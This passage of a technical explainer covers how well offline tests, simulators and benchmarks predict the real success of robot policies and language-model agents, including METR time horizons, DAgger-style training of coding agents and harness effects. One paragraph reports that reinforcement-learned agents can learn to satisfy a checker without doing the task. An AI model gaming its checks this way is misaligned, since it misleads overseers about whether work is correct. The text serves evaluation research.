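Only five measures passed, and only among 21 versions of one policy type that all performed the plugging-in step. Their correlations with success ranged from −0.70 to −0.80, while held-out loss had a correlation of +0.08. All five describe how long, fast or jerky the hand's predicted path is, and they correlate so strongly with one another that they amount to a single measure. A policy whose predictions jump about from frame to frame tends to hover at the socket without lining up the connector. Except for one that compares the path's length with a reference, the five measures don't involve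 the expert's actions.

No measure predicted how often the hand picked up the connector. Abbas and colleagues think this is because grasps fail at first contact, and replayed recordings can't show how the connector responds to the policy's own touch. They recommend using offline measures to shortlist policies of the same type, then testing those on the robot.

### Simulators as a middle way

A full run in a simulator includes agent-caused shift, but it adds external shift, because the simulated images, contacts and traffic differ from the real ones. Codevilla and colleagues expect the link between prediction error and driving performance to be weak on real roads too, but they don't know whether the details of their correlations would be the same there.

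To check a simulator, researchers run the same policies in the simulator and in reality, then correlate the two sets of success rates. They should also report the differences between the simulated and real rates.

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 40% |
| C | 70% | 35% |
| D | 60% | 15% |

The simulator ranks the policies correctly, with a Pearson's r of 0.96, but it overstates their success rates by 40 percentage points on average. A developer could use it to choose policy A but not to decide whether A is reliable enough to deploy.

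Huang and colleagues write that scores on SIMPLER, a set of simulated robot tasks, correlate strongly with real performance across various policies. Its developers achieved this by carefully adjusting the simulator's settings and images. Adding a new task takes time and specialist knowledge, and a good match on the old tasks doesn't guarantee a good match on the new one. For driving, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes AlpaSim, which generates realistic camera images during full runs instead of using a game engine's graphics.

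Correlations can also weaken when a developer uses a test to predict simulator results and the simulator to predict real driving. Pseudo-simulation, a test on recorded scenes, had a correlation of 0.89 with a simulator. If that simulator had a correlation of 0.90 with real driving for the same set of policies, the test's correlation with real driving could be anything from 0.60 to almost 1.

### How many runs a comparison needs

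Real runs give the most relevant evidence, but a few runs leave a wide margin of error. The earlier calculation for recorded runs without a disagreement also applies to real runs without a failure. If all n runs succeed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For 20 runs, that limit is 14%.

| Runs, all successful | Upper limit on the failure rate (one-sided) | Upper limit from a two-sided interval |
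|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 31% |
| 20 | 14% | 17% |
| 50 | 6% | 7% |
| 100 | 3% | 4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The last column is for ranges with a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which Abbas and colleagues report. For three of their policy types, the best version plugged in the connector in all ten trials. Any of the three could still have a true failure rate of up to 31%, so these results don't show which is best.

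Comparing two imperfect policies takes more runs. If one succeeds 70% of the time and the other 80%, a developer needs about 290 runs of each for an 80% chance of finding a difference significant at the 5% level. For success rates of 50% and 80%, about 40 runs of each are enough.

Too few runs also make a good offline measure look worse than it is. Suppose the true success rates of a group of policies have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With ten runs per policy, chance adds an error of about the same size to the observed rates. A measure that predicted the true rates perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.7 with the observed rates, or about 0.9 with 50 runs per policy. This may partly explain why Cowling found no correlation among versions with equal data, most of which had ten runs each.

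Running each policy more times doesn't make up for a narrow choice of policies. Huang and colleagues give a 95% interval of −0.90 to −0.80 for their rank correlation of −0.87. They calculated the interval by resampling runs of the same 27 policies, so it doesn't show how much the correlation would change with different policies.

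## From step accuracy to finished tasks in language-model agents

A language-model agent usually passes or fails a whole task, while many tests grade one step at a time. Developers often use a simple formula to get from one to the other. If the agent takes each step correctly with probability p, a single mistake ruins the task, and mistakes are independent of each other, then

P(task finished) = pᵀ

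For 100 steps at 99.5% accuracy per step, this formula gives the 61% success rate calculated earlier. It gives 37% at 99% accuracy and 90% at 99.9%. At 99.5%, the formula forecasts a 39% failure rate, while the earlier limit of Tε only guaranteed a rate of at most 50%, but the formula needs stronger assumptions.

The formula leaves out agent-caused shift because it counts a task as failed at the first mistake. A step-scored test could therefore measure p, provided that every mistake causes the task to fail and p is the same at every step of every task. The table shows how much the success rate changes when one of these conditions does not hold.

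| Agent | Success over 100 steps | Over 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Errs on 0.5% of steps, always fatally | 61% | 13% |
| Errs on 0.1% of steps in half of the tasks and 0.9% in the rest, always fatally | 65% | 35% |
| Errs on 2% of steps, always fatally | 13% | 0.03% |
| Errs on 2% of steps but repairs 90% of its errors | 82% | 45% |

The agents in the first two rows have the same average step accuracy. The second agent finishes more long tasks because most of its errors fall in the harder half. The agents in the last two rows would get the same score on a step-scored test, since the test doesn't measure whether an agent repairs its mistakes.

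The formula can also overestimate success on long tasks when p is measured on short ones, because some models become less accurate as their context grows or fills with their own mistakes.

A developer can partly check the formula by counting the recorded runs without errors. At 99.5% accuracy on 1,000 runs of 100 steps, the formula predicts about 606 such runs. If there are 800, the errors are concentrated in fewer runs than the formula predicts, and it overstates the failure rate even if the agent never recovers from an error.

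### A half-life for agents

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has collected data on how success falls as tasks get longer. Its agents attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it measures each task's length by how long a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which METR first released in March 2025, introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. (The agent itself is usually several times faster than a person.)

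The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of these data in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent which has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of human working time. This is a constant *hazard rate*, the same assumption that describes radioactive decay. For a task of length t and an agent with a 50% horizon of h,

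P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the pᵀ formula with human minutes in place of steps. Ord reasons that a long task may be a chain of subtasks, each of which the agent has to get right. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.322, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

Ord found that this curve fitted the results of METR's agents about as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about 4. People's results did not fit the curve. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would predict 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting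 earlier mistakes. He also noted that the data combine people of different ability, which by itself makes success fall more slowly than a constant hazard predicts.

### Why the 80% horizon can be so short

A constant hazard fits Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. Its 50% horizon on METR's original suite was about 4 hours 49 minutes, a figure discussed in AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. The 50% horizon was therefore 10.7 times the 80% horizon. Under a constant hazard, the ratio would have been 3.1 and the 80% horizon 93 minutes.

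Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it was predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take human experts that long. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If it had had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, it would have succeeded in six out of six attempts on fewer than 2% of them.

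A hypothetical example shows how this widens the gap. Suppose an agent faces three equally common kinds of task and has a constant hazard on each, with half-lives of 30 minutes, 5 hours and 50 hours.

| Task length | Hard kind | Medium kind | Easy kind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 minutes | 48% | 93% | 99% | 80% |
| 4 hours 15 minutes | 0.3% | 55% | 94% | 50% |

The ratio between the two horizons is 3.1 for each kind of task but 8 for the mixture. The "80% horizon" also becomes ambiguous, because it is 1 hour 37 minutes for a task of medium difficulty but 32 minutes for a task picked at random. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* allows for such differences between tasks with a model borrowed from exam scoring, in which a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes a human, plus a random amount specific to that task.

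METR's method of calculation also widens the gap. It fits a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length,

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

and takes both horizons from this curve. The number β sets how steeply success falls, and the ratio between the horizons is 4^(1/β). A ratio of 10.7 corresponds to a β of 0.58.

In an analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) attributes the shallow curves of recent models partly to failures on very easy tasks. A steep curve gives these failures almost no probability, so the fitting method penalises it heavily, much as the log loss penalised the policy that failed badly on 1% of its tasks. A shallower curve avoids this penalty but lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. The suite also has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the long end of the curve.

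METR's analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a model with a strictly better record can receive a lower headline figure, its 50% horizon. The model's 50% horizon was about 12 hours, and its 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes. When METR counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, but the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours.

Errors in the human times flatten the curve further. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. After a rough correction, the horizons for Opus 4.6 were 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 6. When METR also gave every model the same slope, the ratio fell to 5.2. METR warns that the correction is very uncertain, but without it, the shared-slope version still best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The unusually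 high ratios of single models may therefore be mostly noise, although even the lower ratios are well above 3.1.

### Does the hazard fall during a task?

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which survival researchers use when a hazard changes over time:

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. This result persuaded Ord to give up the constant-hazard model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He puts the typical κ for models at about 0.6, which makes the 50% horizon 6.6 times the 80% horizon. He was puzzled that Opus 4.5 had a κ similar to other models', because a lower κ would have explained its unusual ratio between the two horizons.

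The Weibull and logistic curves fit about equally well. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull fit better for seven models and the logistic fit better for seven others. The curves differ mainly in their predictions for high success rates, as the next table shows for an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 93 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
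| Logistic, β = 1 | 72 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 44 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Logistic, β = 0.58 | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |

A developer who needs 99% reliability can't calculate the 99% horizon from the 50% horizon just by assuming a plausible curve. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 tasks to tell the plausible curves apart at very high success rates.

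Hamilton reads the falling hazard as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work, but METR's data don't establish this, because they record whether each run succeeded and the fit doesn't use when a run went wrong. In the example with three kinds of task, the agent never becomes more reliable during a task. The overall hazard still falls because most runs on the hard tasks fail early, so the remaining runs are mostly on easier tasks. Researchers would need to examine the steps within runs to find out whether agents recover. METR's original paper attributes longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which also counts against the assumption that every mistake is fatal.

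### METR's latest suite

By 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the strongest models well. When METR (2026) introduced an enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1, it noted that even this suite had few tasks the latest models could not do. It later marked all time-horizon estimates above 16 hours as unreliable.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This account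 is third-hand and gives no success rate. If it means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon would be about 4 to 13 hours, based on ratios of 3.1 to 10.7 between the 50% and 80% horizons.

These horizons come from full runs, so they include the effects of agent-caused shift, but they apply only to the tasks in the suite. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work. The difference would be a result of external shift.

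### Training coding agents in the states they reach

Researchers can directly test how much agent-caused shift matters by training one agent on the expert's states and another partly on states it reaches itself, using the same amount of data, and then comparing their full runs. If this shift is a large part of the problem, the second agent should finish more tasks.

Lauffer and colleagues, who measured how coding agents drift away from their expert turn by turn, used the following method.

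1. The student starts on a software problem.
2. At a random turn between 0 and 30, the expert takes over and finishes the run. It isn't told that another model wrote the earlier turns.
3. The researchers keep the run only if the final patch passes the unit tests and the agent hasn't got stuck repeating itself.
4. The student trains on the expert's turns but not on its own.

In an on-policy expert correction, the student starts a run, and the expert takes over partway through and finishes it. In one such run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, and the expert then found and fixed it. Ordinary DAgger asks the expert for only one action in each state, so it doesn't produce a finished run to test.

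The 32-billion-parameter student had already trained on 2,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also the expert. The table shows the student's success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems, after different kinds of further training.

| Further training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 complete expert runs | 39.0% |
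| 961 corrections and 2,000 complete expert runs | 40.0% |
| The same, but also training on the student's own turns | 31.8% |

The second and fourth rows use almost the same number of runs, so the difference of 4 percentage points between them is the fairest estimate of the gain from corrections. The estimate isn't very precise, because with 500 problems and independent results its standard error would be about 3 points, without counting variation between training runs.

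The corrections worked best when the researchers mixed them with complete expert runs. This resembles the finding in robotics that noisy recordings alone can miss the expert's normal path. Later takeovers seemed to help slightly more than early ones. In a smaller experiment, takeovers in turns 16–30 led to 32.6% of problems being solved, compared with 31% for turns 0–6. One would expect this if later states differ more from the expert's, but the gap is only eight problems.

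The last row of the table shows that training on the student's own states isn't enough. Imitating the student's turns removed nearly all of the gain, even though every run ended in a working patch. A successful run can still contain bad steps, and training on the whole run teaches those too.

Li and colleagues stay closer to the original DAgger by having the teacher label every state. At each turn, a random draw decides whether the student or the teacher acts, and the teacher acts less often as training goes on. In a second version, the student starts each run and the teacher finishes it, much as in the corrections above. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model from the same family.

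They compared this with three other methods. Behaviour cloning used the teacher's successful runs. In *on-policy distillation*, the student acts alone and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each word in the states the student reaches. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, compares several attempts at the same task and makes the actions in the better ones more likely. The next table shows each method's success on 466 problems from SWE-bench Verified.

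| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behaviour cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger with mixed turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points with one student and 3.6 with the other. Each gap is only slightly larger than its standard error, but the methods rank in the same order for both students. The comparison with GRPO is less fair because GRPO trained on 293 tasks, while the other methods' training set had 2,338.

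The results suggest that cloning mostly taught the 4B student to finish tasks, while DAgger also improved the quality of its patches. Before training, the student submitted a patch for 52% of the problems, and 21% of those patches were correct. After cloning, it submitted a patch for 98%, and 23% of those were correct. With DAgger, 28% of submitted patches were correct. These correctness rates aren't strictly comparable, because the untrained student may have submitted patches mainly for easier problems.

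Li and colleagues also applied the same measure of divergence from the teacher to the other 4B students. The cloned student's divergence rose again late in training, but it stayed near 0.10 for both versions of DAgger. Early in training, on-policy distillation still had a divergence of about 0.126 and solved 13% of a 100-problem sample, compared with 20% for DAgger. In these few comparisons, students that diverged less from the teacher in their own states solved more problems.

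The divergence can't predict the success rate. It is an average per token (a word or part of a word), so it adds up over a run. At 0.10 per token, the total over 1,000 tokens is 100, which means the student's text is typically around e¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the teacher's policy than under its own. A guarantee based on matching whole runs would therefore be useless, yet the student solved 27% of the problems. Most of the differences must be in wording or in choices that don't affect the result.

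*LLM4Cov* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to programs that test computer-chip designs. A simulator measures *coverage*, the share of a design that a test program exercises. The student writes several drafts, the teacher revises the one with the lowest coverage, and the student trains on the revision that raises coverage most. In later stages, the student can also learn from its own revisions. The resulting 4-billion-parameter agent passed 69.2% of the benchmark's problems, 5.3 percentage points more than its teacher.

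The imitation bounds compare an agent only with its expert, so they can't predict such a result. Here the simulator's results determine which of the teacher's answers the student copies. The agent also sees only the design, its latest draft and the simulator's feedback, not the full history. Two runs that reach the same draft and feedback are then in the same state, so there are fewer ways to depart from the training data. Dropping the history raised the untrained teacher's pass rate from 59.5% to 63.9% but barely changed the untrained student's.

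### Step scores and full runs on websites and phones

Web and phone agents both have benchmarks that score individual steps and benchmarks that score whole tasks. For web agents, Mind2Web scores steps, and the later Online-Mind2Web grades whole tasks on live websites. For phone agents, AndroidControl scores actions on screens from recorded sessions, and AndroidWorld tests full runs.

The difference between an agent's two scores doesn't directly measure agent-caused shift. AndroidControl and AndroidWorld use different tasks and apps, so the difference also includes external shift and a change in what counts as success. A live website may also have changed since someone saved its pages. *Why Generate a Click?*, the 2026 paper with results on both Mind2Web steps and WebArena runs, has the same limitation. To isolate agent-caused shift, a developer would have to run both tests on the same tasks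 and app versions, with a grader that accepts every valid action.

Agents with the same step accuracy can have very different task completion rates. Suppose an agent matches the recorded action on 90% of steps and its tasks take seven steps.

| What happens on the other 10% of steps | Tasks finished |
|---|---|
| Every mismatch is fatal | 48% |
| Six in ten mismatches are valid alternatives, and the rest are fatal | 75% |
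| As above, but the agent also repairs half of its real errors | 87% |

This is one way agents can do better live than on recordings, as UItron reported. The table can also rank agents wrongly. An agent that matches 93% of steps but whose mismatches are all fatal would finish 60% of its tasks, fewer than an agent in either of the last two rows.

UI-S1, a 2025 paper on a phone agent, uses a *semi-online* test that falls between the two kinds. The screens still come from a recording, but the context contains the agent's own earlier reasoning and actions instead of the annotator's. The test stops at the first action that doesn't match the recording, and it scores how far the agent got and whether it reached the end. UI-S1 reports that this score tracked results on AndroidWorld more closely than ordinary step scores did.

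The semi-online test covers one part of agent-caused shift, the effect of the agent's own words on its later choices. An agent that writes confusing reasoning at step 2 has to work with it at step 3. The test also shows how mismatches are distributed across runs, which an average over steps doesn't show. With 90% accuracy at every step and independent mismatches, an agent would get through 67% of a seven-step task on average and finish 48% of its tasks. If the same number of mismatches were concentrated in a few tasks, it would finish more.

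The test still can't measure what an agent does after a wrong tap, because no recorded screen follows it. An agent that would press back and continue gets the same score as one that couldn't recover, and the test also ends if an agent takes a valid alternative route, just as it does after a mistake. A close correlation with AndroidWorld would make the score useful for ranking similar agents, but their success rates could be much higher or lower than the score.

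### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the agent acts in its training environments, a checker grades the result, and training makes the actions in successful runs more likely. The agent then trains on states it reached itself, so the mismatch behind the bounds for cloned agents no longer applies in those environments. Li and colleagues compare the methods by where each gets its states and answers.

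| Method | Who produces the states | What the agent learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Expert | The expert's actions |
| DAgger | A mixture that shifts towards the agent | The expert's actions |
| On-policy distillation | Agent | The expert's probabilities for the agent's actions |
| Reinforcement learning | Agent | The reward for the agent's actions |

An agent trained purely by reinforcement learning may have no expert to disagree with, so ε has no clear meaning. If a developer scores such an agent on recorded steps, a low score may only show that the agent has learned a different way to do the task.

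The usual argument for held-out tests is valid again if the developer scores whole runs instead of individual steps. Although each step in a run affects the next, the run normally doesn't affect which task the agent gets next. Suppose the agent finishes 300 of 500 new tasks drawn at random from the same source as its future tasks. Its success rate in use should then be within about 4 percentage points of 60%, however long the tasks are. The developer doesn't need a recovery cost or coverage ratio to calculate this, because every run already includes the consequences of the agent's mistakes.

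The same argument holds for a cloned agent in a full-run test. A cloned agent may encounter its own mistakes for the first time in the test, while an agent trained by reinforcement learning on its own runs has already encountered many of them and been rewarded for responses that led to success. This may be why the Qwen3 thinking models stayed accurate after a history full of errors, although that experiment didn't isolate the effect of their training.

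Practice helps only if some attempts succeed. If an agent finishes a task 8% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail about half the time, and GRPO then has no better attempt to learn from. Li and colleagues' small students hardly improved with GRPO. Developers therefore often begin with cloning and continue with reinforcement learning. The recordings still influence which states the agent reaches early in practice, but its later runs increasingly replace them.

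Some agent-caused shift can remain even in the training environments. The final agent differs slightly from the versions that produced the last runs it trained on. During training, the agent also stops visiting states it has learned to avoid, so it may get little recent practice recovering from them. Both gaps are small as long as the agent keeps acting as it did in training, and a full-run test on similar tasks would reveal their effect.

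Most of the remaining gap between test and deployment therefore comes from external shift. External shift can also bring back agent-caused shift. If a tool starts returning a new kind of error message and the agent responds badly, it may then have to act from states it never reached during training.

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the checker accepts, so an agent may learn to satisfy the checker without doing the task. METR therefore looks for such runs, partly by hand, before it calculates a horizon. If the same faulty checker grades both training and testing, the test score can accurately predict how often the checker will accept the agent's work but still overstate how often that work is correct.

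## Tasks, tools and users that differ from the test

A full-run score already includes the harm from an agent's own mistakes, but it comes from a single environment. After deployment, a website may get a new layout, a tool may return errors in another format, and users may phrase requests in ways the test authors didn't anticipate. The argument behind the T²ε limit also gives a limit on the loss from these changes when it is applied to two runs of the same agent, one in the tested environment and one in the deployed environment.

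Let δ be the largest total variation between the two environments' responses to the same action in the same state. If δ is 0.1%, we can pair the runs so that an identical action in an identical state has an identical result at least 999 times in 1,000. Start both runs on the same task and give the agent the same random numbers in each. It then acts identically until the environments respond differently, which happens during a run with a probability of at most Tδ. After that, the deployed run can cost up to 1 more at each remaining step, or T in total. If the starting tasks differ too, with a total variation of δ₀, the runs may be apart from the beginning. Together this gives

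J(deployed) ≤ J(tested) + T²δ + Tδ₀

For 100 steps and δ = 0.1%, the changed responses add at most 10 steps. If 5% of the deployed tasks are of a kind missing from the test, and the rest occur in the tested proportions, δ₀ is 5% and adds at most 5 more. When a checker marks each task only as pass or fail, the failure rate rises by at most Tδ + δ₀, or 15 percentage points. At δ = 1%, the changed responses add at most 100 steps, which is the length of the whole run.

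Renaming a single tool makes δ equal to 1, because every call to it then fails. The proof also works with the average difference over the states and actions in the tested runs, since the runs can first diverge only in a state that the test reached. A developer can estimate this average by restoring those states in the new environment, repeating the agent's actions and comparing the responses. If the agent calls the renamed tool on 1% of its steps, the average is 1%. If each step independently has a 1% chance of calling the tool, about 63% of 100-step runs call it at least once.

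The limit is also lower here if the agent can recover from a changed response. Let v be the most that one changed response can add to the agent's remaining cost if everything afterwards works as it did in the test. Changed responses then add at most vTδ to the cost, which is half a step in the first example if v = 5. Unlike the recovery cost u, v depends on how well the agent recovers, so a developer can measure it by inserting unexpected responses into test runs.

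### The limit for a single prediction

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues gave a well-known limit for predictions that don't affect later inputs in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). For every rule in a class,

error in use ≤ error in the test + D + λ

D measures how much the deployed inputs differ from the test inputs. Any two rules in the class disagree at some rate on the test inputs and at some rate on the deployed ones, and D is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs of rules. λ is the smallest sum of test error and deployed error that any single rule in the class can achieve.

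The proof of the limit uses the rule that achieves λ as a reference rule. A rule can be wrong in use only where it disagrees with the reference rule or where the reference rule is wrong. The rate at which the two rules disagree is at most D higher in use than in the test, where it is at most the sum of their test errors. Adding these terms gives the limit.

A developer can estimate D from deployed inputs without knowing the right answers, but λ depends on those answers. Suppose a car's brakes have worn, and its camera records the same images as before, but on 30% of them the car should now brake earlier. D is zero because the inputs haven't changed. Any rule gets each of those images wrong either in the test or on the road, so λ is at least 30%. A car that had a test error of 1% and still uses its old rule could have an error of 31% on the road, and the developer couldn't detect this from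 unlabelled images alone, however many they collected.

If only the inputs change and the class contains the right rule, λ is zero. A developer can rarely confirm this without labelling some deployed inputs. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) cites a later result by Ben-David and Urner that adapting to new inputs is impossible in general without assumptions about how they relate to the old ones. For an agent, even D is hard to estimate in advance, because the deployed inputs depend on what the agent does.

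### Changes in equipment, wording and software

Measured effects of such changes can be large. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) collects results from agents for industrial maintenance. One benchmark it covers, PHMForge, has 99 tasks about predicting faults in machines. The best agent solved 80.8% of the tasks overall, but a much smaller share under some conditions.

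| What changed | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment: motors instead of bearings | 84.1% | 42.7% |
| Users: vague requests in an operator's style | 80.6% | 48.6% |
| Tools: no specialist tools | 80.8% | 25% |

The equipment comparison may partly show that the motor tasks are harder. The comparison of wordings is better evidence of shift, since an agent that understands a task should do it however the user words the request.

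The software around the model also matters. A *harness* is the program that passes observations to a model, carries out its actions and controls what stays in its context. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the agent has to work out.

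ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter". With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapter uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
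|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness changed the score by more than 35 points at every level of effort. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, the model scored higher than it did with the standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

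The T²δ limit doesn't help with a change like this, because a new harness can alter the context at nearly every step, which puts δ close to 1. Readers can also easily mistake the effect of a harness for progress between models. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is still a large improvement.

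The more useful score depends on the decision. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. The adapter is closer to deployment conditions for a developer whose product will use OpenAI's context features. Neither score measures the success rate on ordinary work, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals and, as ARC Prize notes, lack the complexity of the real world.

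How a harness organises the work can also affect performance. Patel and colleagues summarise a study of power-grid maintenance in which changing how the agent planned and checked its steps raised the pass rate from 43.2% to 55.5%. Switching from direct tool calls to a standard protocol only made the agent slower.

### Whether rankings carry over

A simulator can rank robot policies correctly while overstating all their success rates, and a benchmark could do the same for agents. The best-known evidence comes from image classifiers. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models' accuracy on ordinary test images with their accuracy on images from changed conditions. Accuracy usually fell, but on many data sets the results lay close to a line on rescaled axes, so models that did better on the ordinary images generally did better under the changed conditions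 too.

They also found data sets on which the relationship was weak. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Lin and colleagues showed that it can even be reversed on real data, so that models with higher scores on the original test do worse after the change. They argue that earlier studies could have missed such cases because of which models those studies compared. A reversal can happen when the higher-scoring models do better by relying on a cue that is missing or misleading after the change, as the driving agents relied on their own previous action.

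*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents' rankings were more stable than their absolute scores across eight benchmarks and five evaluation protocols. The paper is about saving money by running only some of a benchmark's tasks, so its evidence about deployment is only indirect. The finding does support using a smaller test to choose between agents, even when that test poorly predicts how often they will succeed.

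Patel and colleagues are more pessimistic about rankings. They report on a competition with 149 teams. Teams could see their scores on a public set of tasks, and the organisers then scored them on a hidden set. In the planning track, the rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 among 20 teams. In the execution track, it was −0.13 among 13 teams, with a 95% interval from about −0.64 to +0.45.

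The public planning scores had some value for predicting how teams ranked on the hidden tasks, but the execution scores showed no clear relationship. The average planning score was 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks. However, these correlations cover only a small share of the teams. If those were the strongest entries, their true abilities may have been too similar to rank reliably on any tasks. The 20 planning teams also had only eight different public scores, so many were tied before the hidden test.

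Patel and colleagues propose judging benchmarks by their *predictive validity*, which they define as the rank correlation between scores on the original tasks and scores on new ones. They suggest three ways to measure it.

- The developer ranks agents on a random part of the benchmark and checks the ranking on the rest.
- The developer ranks them on some types of equipment and checks the ranking on another type.
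- The developer rewords the requests, renames the equipment or adds irrelevant details, and checks whether the ranking changes.

They would consider their concern about rankings unfounded if the correlation reached 0.85 on most of these checks. They haven't run the full experiment, and they have no data linking benchmark rankings to results such as how often operators override an agent. They cite a 2019 study of ImageNet classifiers by Recht and colleagues as evidence that ranks fall under modest shift. That study found that accuracy dropped, but models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too.

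Rankings may also depend on which aspect of performance matters to the user. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* scores 15 agents on two benchmarks, GAIA for general assistance and τ-bench for customer service. It measures consistency between runs, the agent's ability to predict its own failures, robustness and safety. The agent with the highest accuracy, 80.0%, came third for overall reliability. An agent with 66.5% accuracy had the same rounded reliability score as one with 79.1%.

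Twelve of the 15 agents scored 0.95 or more for robustness to technical faults, so a test with broken tools would hardly distinguish them. Their scores for coping with reworded instructions ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, and the agent with the highest score solved only half of the tasks. Princeton also found that the same agent's reliability scores could differ substantially between the two benchmarks. An agent that was reliable on open-ended tasks could struggle with structured customer service, and vice versa. Two benchmarks are too few to show which of these differences would appear on a third.

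### When users apply a different standard

The T²δ limit assumes that the test penalizes each result as much as the user would. For coding agents, the test is often a set of unit tests, while the user wants a patch that the project can adopt.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three software projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68% to adjust for their strictness.

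On this scale, the agents' success rates averaged 24 percentage points below their automated test scores. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. Even after the adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been good enough. Some had poor code quality, some broke other parts of the program, and some didn't solve the problem.

The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed. They also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets feedback and revises the patch. METR therefore doesn't interpret the result as a fundamental limit on what the agents could do.

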